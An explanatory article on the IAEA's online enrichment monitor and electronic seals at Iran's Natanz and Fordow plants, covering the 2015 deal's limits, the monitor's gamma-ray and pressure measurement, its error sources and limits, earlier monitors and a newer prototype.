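# Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals at Iran's Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants

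## Uranium enrichment, the 2015 limits and the inspectors' task

Inspectors attach an online enrichment monitor to a pipe in a uranium enrichment plant to measure continuously how enriched the gas flowing through it is. An electronic seal closes a container, cabinet or valve and records when someone opens or disturbs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use, installed its first such monitor at Natanz, in central Iran, in January 2016. Iran allowed the IAEA to use both devices under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal it concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

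The agency removed its monitor in June 2022 at Iran's request, and in 2023 it installed similar devices at Fordow and at a pilot plant at Natanz, outside the deal. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the plants, and by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return. The episode also bears on the newer question of whether always-on sensors could verify an agreement on AI data centres.

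### From natural uranium to weapons material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of the isotope U-238. Only about 0.7% of it is U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most power reactors and in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by mass. This requires a gas, so operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas at modest temperatures. Enrichment relies on the difference of less than 1% between the mass of a UF6 molecule containing U-235 (349 atomic mass units) and one containing U-238 (352).

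A gas centrifuge spins UF6 in a rotor at high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link centrifuges in cascades, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. Each stage of a cascade passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Header pipes serve one or more whole cascades. A feed header brings in fresh UF6, a product header carries off the enriched gas and a tails header carries off the depleted gas. An instrument on a header can therefore measure the pooled output of hundreds of machines.

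Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant splits a mass of feed F into product P and waste W, the work is P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). If the plant starts from natural uranium, leaves 0.3% U-235 in its waste, and returns gas from the later steps to the start once it is depleted to the natural level, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units, most of them in the early steps.

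| Starting level | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Where the level matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 218 kg | 193 units | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | 30 kg | 52 units | Reactor fuel; the deal's ceiling |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 16 units | Research-reactor fuel; start of "highly enriched" |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4 units | Iran's stock before the June 2025 attacks |
| About 90% | 1 kg | None | Weapons |

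Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly three quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% used in a bomb. Enriching it to 20% takes 92% of that work, and enriching it to 60% takes 98%. The step from 3.67% to 20% therefore takes more work than the step from 60% to 90%, and an instrument that detects the first step gives far more warning than one that detects only the second.

The 20% line is also a legal one. The IAEA defines highly enriched uranium as uranium with 20% U-235 or more, and repeats this definition in its reports on Iran (IAEA, 2025). The deal adopted the same threshold. Iran said that its enrichment before the deal was for civilian use, up to 5% to fuel its nuclear facilities and up to 20% to fuel research reactors. The IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks of June 2025, the Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog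 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has long denied seeking a bomb.

### Three plants and four limits

Iran enriched uranium at three declared plants. ThePrint, an Indian news site, notes that Iran built Natanz and Fordow in secret and let inspectors in only when the sites were nearly complete. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015) describes the three plants as they were five months before the deal.

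The Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP) at Natanz, which started up in 2007, was the production plant, and its first hall was designed to hold about 25,000 centrifuges in 144 cascades. By February 2015 Iran had installed 15,420 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges there and 1,008 of the more advanced IR-2m. It was feeding uranium into 9,156 of the IR-1s and none of the IR-2ms. The much smaller Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (PFEP), also at Natanz, has room for six cascades. Iran used two for production and the rest to develop new centrifuges. The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP), which opened in 2011, can hold 2,976 centrifuges in 16 cascades, and had 2,710 installed in 2015. Iran had enriched uranium to 20% at PFEP and FFEP, producing about 448 kg of UF6 at that level before it stopped in January 2014 under an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action.

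The limits of 2015 stand in the technical annex to the deal, which the European External Action Service published as *Annex I*. Four of them shaped the monitoring:

- Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years.
- It would hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years.
- It would run no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades, at FEP, for 10 years.
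- It would enrich no uranium and keep no nuclear material at Fordow, for 15 years.

In February 2015, Iran's stock of UF6 enriched to up to 5% was 7,953 kg, far above the 300 kg cap. The caps on stock and enrichment level depended on each other. If only the level had been capped, Iran could have accumulated tonnes of material with most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium already done. It could have held 300 kg at 60% if only the stock had been capped. The restrictions were meant to delay Iran's ability to produce material for a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), they meant that for at least ten years Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. That estimate covers only Iran's declared plants, not any that inspectors do not know about.

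Some of the limits were harder to check than they look. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in one wing of Fordow, some of them for making stable (non-radioactive) isotopes of elements other than uranium. Inspectors therefore had to confirm that no uranium was present in a building with working centrifuges, where an enrichment monitor has nothing to measure. At PFEP, Iran could go on testing centrifuges with uranium as long as it accumulated no enriched product, so it welded the pipework on the withdrawal headers to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together. The surplus centrifuges from all three plants went into storage in a second hall at FEP, and Iran could take one out only to replace a machine that had failed. Inspectors needed seals and cameras to check whether anyone had moved those thousands of machines.

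### Two sources of obligation

Iran's duties towards inspectors came partly from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified in 1970, and partly from the deal. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, obliges Iran to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material so that the IAEA can verify that none goes to weapons (Hibbs 2015, *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*). Iran declares its material and its plants, and inspectors check the declarations. These duties do not depend on the deal and they outlast it. Iran cannot change the detailed arrangements under the agreement by itself, because Article 39 requires the IAEA's consent.

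An Additional Protocol widens the inspectors' access to places and activities beyond the declared plants. Iran signed one in December 2003, applied it voluntarily until early 2006 and never ratified it. It provisionally resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under the deal.

The deal added measures that go beyond both documents, including the online enrichment monitor and the electronic seals. The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) describes these measures as voluntary commitments, usually called "transparency measures". The IAEA's first quarterly report under the deal, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), lists both devices under the heading "Transparency Measures" and covers the agency's continuing work under the safeguards agreement separately.

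The distinction is more legal than technical. The IAEA was already planning a real-time monitor for centrifuge plants under ordinary safeguards, sped up the work because of the deal, and announced that it would later install the device in other countries. In Iran, though, permission to use it rested on the deal, and paragraph 26 allowed Iran to treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected Iran's claim that it could now reduce its compliance, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the US government read the terms as Iran did.

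In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the voluntary transparency measures, but agreed the same month to go on implementing its safeguards agreement "without limitation". Inspectors could still enter Natanz, but they no longer had a right to the data the enrichment monitor recorded. Hibbs reports that the IAEA's secretariat had pressed for a formal protocol in the 1990s because a state can withdraw voluntary permission at any time.

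### Inspection before 2016

Before the monitor was installed, inspectors determined the enrichment level at Natanz by taking samples of UF6 from the process and shipping them to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They also took environmental samples by swiping surfaces for stray uranium particles, which give indirect evidence of what a plant has been making. Results could take three weeks or longer, and the IAEA attributes most of the delay to shipping.

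When the IAEA's Director General reported on 19 February 2015, the newest environmental results from FEP came from samples that inspectors had taken by 10 November 2014, more than three months earlier. For PFEP the date was 29 November. Inspectors had checked the full inventory at FEP in late November but were still evaluating the results in February. The IAEA relied on Iran's own estimates for everything the plant had produced since 16 November.

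In the gaps between visits and results, inspectors depended on seals and cameras, which the IAEA groups under the term "containment and surveillance". These preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. If an inspector weighs a cylinder of UF6, seals it and finds the seal intact six months later, the original weight is still valid. If the record breaks, the inspector has to measure again, which is sometimes impossible. Inspectors cannot, for example, go back and count centrifuges that left a workshop unobserved. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

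Before 2016, inspectors already had daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow under the interim agreement (IAEA, 2015). According to a Congressional Research Service brief (2026), IAEA and US officials thought at the time that existing safeguards would probably have detected an attempt to use the declared plants for weapons. A three-week laboratory delay is also tolerable against a margin of one year. The monitor at Natanz mainly made measurement faster and saved labour. The IAEA still took some samples for laboratory analysis, which gives a more precise result.

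### Paragraph 67.1

A short paragraph of Annex I, 67.1, permits the devices under the heading "Modern technologies and long term presence of IAEA". It reads best as a bargain in which Iran let the agency use new equipment inside its plants but kept some control over the terms.

Iran accepted three kinds of device: instruments for "on-line enrichment measurement", electronic seals that communicate their status to inspectors within nuclear sites, and other modern technologies that the IAEA has approved and certified. The last category is open-ended, but the equipment has to be in line with internationally accepted IAEA practice, so the agency could not try out methods on Iran that it used nowhere else. Iran also undertook to help with the automatic collection of the readings and their transfer to IAEA working space at each site, but this did not extend to sending them to Vienna. The next paragraph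 of the agreement provided for long-term visas and working space for inspectors.

The deal allowed inspectors to use the monitor for "15 years or longer", which, counted from January 2016, runs at least to January 2031. The 3.67% enrichment ceiling was also to last 15 years, but the cap on centrifuges only 10. If the deal had survived, inspectors would still have had the monitor when Iran could lawfully have added centrifuges.

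The JCPOA paragraph on these devices gave their purpose as "increasing the efficiency of monitoring for this JCPOA". The word "efficiency" fits the record before 2016, when inspectors could already do the job and the negotiators wanted a faster and cheaper way to do it. The words "for this JCPOA" tied the devices to the deal, so once Iran stopped carrying out the deal's transparency measures, the paragraph gave the IAEA no separate claim to keep the equipment running.

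Iran complied with the arrangement while it was in force. On 16 January 2016 the agency confirmed in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) that Iran had permitted the monitors and the electronic seals. A week later Iran resumed enrichment at FEP, now with the monitor in place. The monitor covered one of the four things inspectors had to check under the limits, and they needed other tools for the rest.

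| Question | Limit | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| How enriched? | 3.67% | Online monitor at FEP, with laboratory samples as the more precise check |
| How much? | 300 kg of UF6 | Inventory checks by inspectors, with seals and cameras in between |
| Where? | Natanz only; no uranium at Fordow | Daily access and environmental samples; the Additional Protocol for undeclared places |
| With which machines? | 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades | Inspectors' counts, with seals and cameras on the machines in storage |

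## How the monitor measures enrichment

The IAEA calls the instrument it put on the pipes at FEP the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM). According to *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a team led by the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Los Alamos created the prototype with PNNL's support, and IAEA engineers then turned it into equipment for use in plants. The OLEM sits on the outside of a header pipe. The IAEA explains that a gamma-ray detector measures how much U-235 the pipe contains, while pressure and temperature sensors show the total amount of UF6. The ratio of the two gives the enrichment level.

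### Counting the U-235

U-235 is weakly radioactive, and more than half of its decays release a 186-kiloelectronvolt (keV) gamma ray. U-238 gives no comparable signal at that energy. The pipe wall absorbs a fixed share of these gamma rays, so the number that leave a stretch of pipe each second is proportional to the number of U-235 atoms inside it.

The detector is a sodium iodide crystal. A gamma ray that deposits its energy in the crystal produces a flash of light, and more energetic rays produce brighter flashes. Electronics sort the flashes by brightness into an energy spectrum. Shielding around the crystal blocks much of the radiation from the rest of the plant, and an opening in the shielding, called a collimator, points at the pipe. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that typically completes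 one spectrum every ten minutes and records pressure and temperature about every ten seconds.

Sodium iodide blurs energies, so the 186 keV rays appear as a broad hump in the spectrum. The Oak Ridge engineers programmed several ways to turn that hump into a single number. The simplest is to count everything in a window from 165 to 220 keV. A wider window, from 130 to 220 keV, also includes a weaker U-235 gamma ray at 144 keV, which adds useful counts but lets in more background. Another method draws a sloping line under the hump and counts only what is above it. The most elaborate method fits the theoretical shape of five U-235 peaks to the spectrum.

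All of these leave out the strong X-rays that uranium emits at around 100 keV. Uranium atoms emit these X-rays when gamma rays from U-235 strike them, so the X-ray intensity depends on the amount of U-235 multiplied by the total amount of uranium, rather than on the amount of U-235 alone.

### From a count rate to a percentage

Let C be the total count rate in the chosen window, D the part that comes from uranium deposits on the pipe wall and B the background from the surroundings. What remains, C − D − B, comes from the gas. It is proportional both to the enrichment level E and to the gas density ρ, because a richer gas and a denser gas both put more U-235 in front of the detector. So:

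E = k × (C − D − B) / ρ

Here k is a calibration constant. The density follows from the ideal gas law, ρ = MP/(RT), where M is the mass of one mole of UF6, R is the gas constant, P is the pressure and T is the absolute temperature. M and R are fixed, so they can be folded into k to give one constant, K, and the working formula becomes:

E = K × (C − D − B) × T / P

March-Leuba and colleagues use the density version, and treat D and B as a single background term.

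K depends on everything that affects what fraction of the emitted gamma rays is counted: the diameter, metal and wall thickness of the pipe, the shape of the collimator, the efficiency of the crystal and the choice of energy window. Engineers find K by measuring gas of known enrichment in the same kind of pipe, because a constant found for one kind of pipe doesn't apply to another.

March-Leuba and colleagues at Oak Ridge give a pressure of about 40 torr (a torr is 1/760 of normal atmospheric pressure) for the header pipes that the OLEM was designed for. At that pressure and 25°C, a cubic metre of UF6 weighs about 0.76 kg. With their constant for the wide window, gas at the deal's limit of 3.67% would produce about 13.2 counts per second, and gas at 5% about 17.9. At constant pressure and temperature, a rise in enrichment from 3.67% to 5% is a 36% increase, and it raises the net count rate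 by the same proportion.

Radioactive decay is random, so a count of N has a typical error of √N. Ten thousand counts from the gas, which would take about 13 minutes at 3.67% enrichment, give an error of 1% of the reading before accounting for background. In the Oak Ridge tests, the background in the wide window was about 20 counts per second, more than the gas would have produced at 3.67%. Random variation in the background counts raises the error to about 1.6%, even if the average background is known exactly.

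The table gives the effect of each main error on a reading of 3.67%, at 40 torr and 25°C.

| Source of error | Relative size | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of counting, background known | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| Pressure wrong by 2% | 2% | 0.07 |
| Temperature wrong by 3°C | 1% | 0.04 |
| Calibration constant, wide window | 2.3% | 0.08 |

If these errors are independent, they combine to about 0.14 points, a tenth of the gap between 3.67% and 5%. A single ten-minute reading would therefore be enough to detect a move to 5%, but not to show that a plant running at 3.75% had broken a limit of 3.67%. Inspectors would still need a laboratory sample for that. The monitor measures changes in enrichment more precisely than the level itself, because the error in the calibration constant stays the same from one hour to the next.

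### Deposits on the pipe wall

UF6 reacts with traces of water and leaves solid uranium deposits on the inside of a pipe. The U-235 in these deposits emits the same 186 keV gamma rays as the U-235 in the gas, so the spectrum alone does not show which gamma rays came from the gas. The deposits may also have formed when the plant was enriching to a different level. If they produced twice as many counts as the gas and nobody corrected for them, gas at 3.67% would read as 11%.

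The OLEM's designers knew from the start that deposits were a problem. *Design, modeling and viability analysis of an online uranium Enrichment Monitor* (Smith and Lebrun, 2011) listed the correction for deposits among the prominent uncertainties. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) still described separating the gas signal from a background that includes deposits as the key challenge of the measurement.

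The OLEM uses changes in pressure to separate the gas signal from the signal of deposits in the pipe. When the pressure rises, the pipe holds more gas and the gas signal rises in proportion, while the signal from the deposits stays the same. A plot of count rate against gas density is therefore a straight line, and its slope is proportional to the enrichment level. The line's value at zero density is the count rate of an empty pipe, which comes entirely from deposits and background. The plant doesn't have to stop for the measurement because the pressure in a header pipe already changes when operators attach and remove cylinders.

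If deposits and background together produce 20 counts per second, the total with gas enriched to 3.67% is 26.6 counts per second at 20 torr and 33.2 at 40 torr. Extending the line through those points back to zero pressure gives 20 counts per second. With gas enriched to 5%, the totals would be 29.0 and 37.9. The line would still start at 20, but its slope would be 36% steeper.

This works better when the pressure changes more. If the pipe spent half its time at 20 torr and half at 40, the monitor would need about 8 hours to measure the slope to within 1%. If the pressure moved only between 39 and 41 torr, the same precision would take about five weeks, during which the deposits could grow. Smith and colleagues simulated such cases, including weak pressure changes and large shifts in background, which they expected to be unusual.

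The software can instead use a fixed background where the pressure hardly changes. According to March-Leuba and colleagues, analysts can calculate this background from a single measurement, the known calibration constant and the operator's declared enrichment level. This is circular if inspectors want to check the declaration itself. If a plant declared 3.67% while producing 5%, the calculation would treat the extra 4.8 counts per second as background, and the monitor would keep reading 3.67%. It would still register any later change, and a laboratory sample from the start of the period would show that the declaration was false.

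Radiation from the surroundings can also vary. Some of it comes from energetic gamma rays that lose some energy before reaching the crystal, such as those from protactinium-234, a decay product of U-238. The software can estimate their contribution from the count rate between 250 and 400 keV and adjust the background.

### The operator's pressure gauge

The formula divides by pressure, so any error in the pressure reading passes directly into the result. March-Leuba and colleagues considered using either a dedicated IAEA sensor or a device that picks up the signal from one of the operator's gauges. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants* describes a design that assumes a signal shared with the operator. *Centrifuge Sentries* (Tyler, 2020), a Los Alamos magazine article, likewise describes the pressure measurements as coming mostly from instruments the operator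 controls. An ordinary gauge has to be in contact with the gas, so adding a separate one means opening the operator's pipework, whereas the rest of the OLEM fits on the outside.

Earlier monitors sat close to the cascades, on pipes at very low pressure, where operators regard the pressure as commercially sensitive. The OLEM sits on the other side of the pump from the cascades, outside the cascade hall, where operators are less reluctant to share the pressure. The gas there is also denser and gives a stronger signal.

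Plotting counts against density corrects for a constant pressure error but not for a proportional one. If a gauge always reads 2 torr too high, the line shifts sideways, but its slope stays the same and so does the calculated enrichment. If the gauge overstates every pressure by 36%, the points still fall on a straight line and give the right background, but the slope is too shallow, and gas enriched to 5% appears to be enriched to 3.67%. The monitor's own data would not reveal this error, so inspectors would need a laboratory sample or an independent check of the gauge to find it.

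In *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner proposed a network that would deliver authenticated pressure readings. Authentication shows that a reading came from a particular gauge and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the gauge is correctly calibrated.

The IAEA has asked for a way to measure gas density independently and from outside the pipe. Los Alamos researchers tried measuring how much the pipe wall stretches under pressure. Their laser-based sensor can detect a stretch of tens of parts per billion, or about ten atoms' length around the circumference of the pipes they tested. By 2020 it could measure pressure to within about 5%, but the goal was 1% or better. An error of 5% would shift a 3.67% enrichment reading by about 0.18 percentage points, more than all the errors in the table combined. At that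 stage the sensor could have served as a check against gross falsification of the gauge's readings, but replacing a good gauge with it would have made the enrichment measurement less accurate.

Oak Ridge had tried another method a few years before the OLEM. *Fissile Flow and Enrichment Monitor for GCEP Advanced Safeguards Application* (2010) describes a laboratory test in which researchers inferred a pump's inlet pressure from the pump's speed and electricity use.

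### Earlier monitors

Enrichment had been measured through pipe walls long before 2016. Strittmatter (1982) described a sodium iodide monitor for the UF6 gas fed into an enrichment plant. It was accurate to better than 1% of the reading for gas between 0.72% and 5.4% U-235. One of his test cases was gas at 700 torr, close to atmospheric pressure and more than 15 times the pressure in the OLEM's header pipes. Dense gas gives a strong signal, so enrichment was harder to measure in the product pipes of centrifuge cascades, where the gas is much thinner.

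The IAEA's first continuous monitor for those pipes was CEMO, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor, which British researchers developed for the agency. Baker, Dekker and colleagues, who worked for Urenco, the company that ran the plants, describe its trials in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (1994). CEMO counted the 186 keV gamma rays much as the OLEM does, but it determined the amount of gas by sending 22 keV X-rays through the pipe and measuring how many the gas absorbed. It therefore needed no gauge from the operator. The X-rays came from a small source of radioactive cadmium-109, which loses half its strength in about 15 months, so someone has to replace it.

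CEMO gave a yes-or-no result on whether a cascade was producing only low-enriched uranium. An early version with four detectors was installed on pipes at Capenhurst in England in 1989, and eight detectors monitored eight cascades there from July 1992. According to Baker and colleagues, the instrument confirmed low-enriched production without any risk of a false alarm, even allowing for a statistical error of three standard deviations. It also registered interruptions in the gas flow.

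At Capenhurst, engineers fitted one of the trial's eight detectors while its cascade was still under vacuum, so they could follow the signal as gas first entered the pipe. They found from later interruptions in the flow that deposits were contributing more than twice as much signal as the gas, and they had to adjust the calibration constants. A short trial at Almelo in the Netherlands tested a single CEMO on the combined output of several cascades, an arrangement closer to the OLEM's position on a shared header. Over two days of measurements on gas enriched to about 4%, the readings varied roughly as much as counting statistics would predict.

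A second forerunner, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM), had a more precise detector. Inspectors used it during visits to Capenhurst, as an alternative to continuous monitoring. The US Department of Energy also had one at its Portsmouth plant in Ohio, where it was diluting surplus highly enriched uranium to low-enriched material and had invited the IAEA to check the work. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999) describes how a cooled germanium detector counted the 186 keV gamma rays, while a cobalt-57 source made all the uranium in the pipe emit X-rays, which were used to measure the total uranium. Inspectors used the monitor at Portsmouth from December 1997 to October 1998, on one pipe of highly enriched gas and one of low-enriched gas.

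The OLEM also grew out of the monitoring of a similar dilution programme in Russia. It was originally meant to monitor a US–Russian agreement on diluting highly enriched uranium, according to *OLEM* (2016), a description by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the work. Oak Ridge had installed a monitor for that programme at Novouralsk in the Urals in early 1999. March-Leuba, one of its designers, later worked on the OLEM.

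*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) describes the Novouralsk instrument, which worked on a different principle. A californium-252 source sent neutrons into the pipe, where they split some of the U-235 atoms. A shutter opened and closed in front of the source, so the fragments travelled down the pipe in pulses, and detectors further along picked up their gamma rays. The time a pulse took to reach the detectors gave the speed of the gas, and its strength gave the amount of U-235. Deposits did not affect the result because they don't travel with the gas. Fragments from the highly enriched pipe also showed up after the point where the streams mixed, which was evidence that the operator was diluting the material. The OLEM has no neutron source, so it cannot use this method to avoid interference from wall deposits.

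| Monitor | U-235 | Total uranium | Radioactive source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEMO | 186 keV gamma rays | Absorption of X-rays by the gas | Cadmium-109 |
| CHEM at Portsmouth | 186 keV gamma rays | X-rays from the uranium itself | Cobalt-57 |
| Flow monitor at Novouralsk | Gamma rays from fission fragments | Not measured | Californium-252 |
| OLEM | 186 keV gamma rays | Pressure and temperature | None |

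*On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014) says that the OLEM drew on lessons from operating both CEMO and CHEM. The OLEM had to measure the enrichment percentage, whereas CEMO only had to distinguish low-enriched from highly enriched gas. At a large commercial plant, the IAEA could put monitors on the feed, product and tails pipes and combine their readings with separate weight measurements to keep an account of the U-235 entering and leaving. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* estimates that a plant with eight production units might need 24 detectors for this.

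### Laboratory and field tests

Oak Ridge tested the OLEM's components from 4 to 15 August 2014 on a flow loop, a closed circuit in which a pump circulates UF6. March-Leuba and colleagues used gas at five enrichment levels, 0.71%, 2.97%, 4.62%, 6.0% and 93.7%, at pressures from about 6 to 57 torr. They mounted the detector on a nominal 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe. Before each run, they treated the metal with fluorine to limit reactions with the gas, and they used an infrared instrument to confirm that the loop contained mostly UF6. The UF6 pressure still fell slowly and hydrogen fluoride built up, a sign that the gas was reacting with water. They never found the source of the water, but the UF6 losses were too small to matter.

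The team set the calibration constant using the 4.62% gas, which gave the most consistent data, at seven pressures, and checked it against the other four enrichment levels. The uncertainty in the constant ranged from 1.3% for the method that draws a line under the hump to 2.6% for the five-peak fit. The team concluded that the constant was consistent across all the enrichment levels and pressures.

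Their table of count rates only partly supports this. With the constant for the narrow window, the rates for the 93.7% gas give enrichments within about 2% of the true value. At 57 torr, though, the rate for the 6.0% gas gives about 5.6%, which is 7% too low. The pressure readings were uncertain by about 1 torr, or less than 2% at that pressure, which is too little to explain the gap. The method that draws a line under the hump gives 6.0% from the same spectrum and pressure, so the background subtraction is the more likely cause. The loop was also clean compared with a plant that has run for years.

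The team tested the background correction separately, on computer-generated data. They simulated 100 hours of gas at 5% enrichment, with the pressure sweeping between 10 and 50 torr and a background that either rose and fell or jumped. The three correction methods gave average results between 4.98% and 5.01%, with a spread of less than 1%. Pressure sweeps that wide are close to ideal for separating the signal of the gas from that of deposits, so this was a test of the mathematics more than of performance in a plant.

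The prototypes also had a field trial, which Ely, Lebrun and colleagues described in October 2014 as recent. After the first deployment, Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, all IAEA staff, reported higher precision than that of earlier online monitors in *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (2016).

More detailed field results exist for a similar instrument, the Advanced Enrichment Monitor (AEM), which Los Alamos built and tested at Capenhurst. Like the OLEM, it used the 186 keV gamma rays. One version also relied on a pressure reading, as the OLEM does, while the other measured the gas by sending X-rays through the pipe from an electrically powered tube. Lombardi (2012), in *From the Lab to the Real World*, reports an error well below 1% of the reading over about two months. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012) also reports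 accuracy normally better than 1%, but records sudden jumps of about 2% in the version without X-rays, possibly because of clock errors. Analysts had to process the data afterwards, which was slow and expensive.

The same presentation found the X-ray version just as accurate as the other. This matters to the dispute over pressure gauges because an X-ray tube would let inspectors do without the operator's reading and would not need a radioactive source. But the tube's output has to stay stable for months, and the pipe wall absorbs far more of the X-rays than the gas does, so a small error in the assumed wall thickness matters. The OLEM's designers chose the simpler instrument and accepted its dependence on the gauge.

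The Capenhurst results are the best evidence that a monitor of this type can reach 1% in a working plant, but the operator was helping with the trial and the instrument was different.

### A prototype that measures deposits directly

In January 2026, PNNL announced the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES), a possible successor to the OLEM. James Ely, who had led the IAEA team that evaluated the OLEM, led the work. The UGES is meant to measure gas and deposits separately and at the same time, without waiting for the pressure to change.

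*A Next Generation On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype* (Ely, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023) explains that the current OLEM first records the data, and analysts then estimate the deposits by extrapolating the count rate as the gas changes. According to PNNL, this takes experts and extra time, and makes the result less certain.

The UGES replaces the single sodium iodide crystal with an array of detectors made of cadmium zinc telluride, a semiconductor, behind collimators of two different shapes. Gas fills the whole pipe, while deposits lie only on its surface, so changing the shape of the opening changes the proportions in which the two contribute. If G is the signal from the gas and W the signal from the wall, the two count rates are:

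C₁ = a₁G + b₁W

C₂ = a₂G + b₂W

Calibration supplies the four coefficients, and two equations are enough to find both unknowns. The gas signal is:

G = (b₂C₁ − b₁C₂) / (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The method works only if the two openings give clearly different proportions of gas and wall signal. If the proportions are similar, the denominator is close to zero and small statistical errors in the counts become large errors in G.

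The idea is much older than the prototype. Baker and colleagues cite papers from 1989 and 1990 on a "two geometry" method for enrichment plants. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) describes a laboratory version that Los Alamos built with separate detectors, one mainly for gas and one mainly for deposits. At PNNL, Ely, Guerrero and colleagues were still modelling and simulating in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (2021), two years before the first prototype results.

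The UGES weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kg) and is about half the size and weight of the OLEM, which makes it easier to install. It would be most useful in a plant that runs at steady pressure, where the OLEM has to rely on an assumed background. It still needs a trustworthy pressure reading, because the gamma rays indicate only the amount of U-235 and the calculation has to divide by the density of the gas.

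By January 2026, PNNL had built the prototype and tested it in its own laboratory. PNNL claimed in its announcement that the prototype was more accurate than the OLEM, but gave no figures. The next tests were due to take place at an IAEA centre in the United Kingdom over the following months, which would be long enough for deposits to build up in the pipes. Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) reported that field testing would follow.

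## What an enrichment reading can and cannot show

A reading from the monitor shows only the enrichment level of the gas in that pipe at that time. The US Department of Energy compares this to finding the share of yellow marbles among all those rolling through a pipe. The reading doesn't show how much gas is in the pipe or how enriched the gas in other pipes is.

Inspectors have to know more than the enrichment level of the gas. March-Leuba and colleagues cite an IAEA model approach from 2006, which lists three violations that inspectors at a centrifuge plant should detect in time. The operator might remove some of the declared uranium, make extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed, or enrich beyond the declared maximum. Only the last involves gas at the wrong enrichment level, so an operator could commit the other two while every enrichment reading stayed normal and correct.

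### Quantity

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, enriches it to 3.67% and leaves 0.3% U-235 in the waste. The U-235 going in has to equal the U-235 coming out, so the plant must produce about 122 kg of product and 878 kg of waste. If the operator declares 110 kg of product and hides the other 12 kg, the monitor reads 3.67% throughout. Inspectors would find the shortfall by weighing cylinders.

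In *Design, modeling and viability analysis of an online uranium Enrichment Monitor*, Smith and Lebrun planned to pair the readings with cylinder weights, because multiplying the average enrichment of a cylinder's contents by the mass of uranium gives the mass of U-235. Scales under the cylinders, called load cells, can track the weight as the cylinders fill.

The monitor alone can't provide a cylinder's average enrichment, because each reading must be weighted by the amount of gas that flowed while it was taken. If a cylinder receives 90 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and 10 kg enriched to 5%, its contents average 3.80%. But if the 10 kg took half of the filling time, a simple average of the readings would be 4.34%.

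Measuring gas flow from outside the pipe is still a research problem. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measured the density of stationary UF6 to within 5% in five minutes, but it tested the method on flowing gas using only substitutes for UF6.

### One header, many cascades

A header pipe mixes the gas from its cascades, so a reading is an average in which each cascade counts in proportion to its flow. Suppose that 30 cascades with equal flow share a header, and that 29 of them produce 3.67% while one produces 20%. The mixture then reads:

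(29 × 3.67 + 20) / 30 = 4.21%

This is 0.54 percentage points above the normal reading, about four times the 0.14-point error estimated earlier for a single ten-minute reading, so inspectors would probably notice it.

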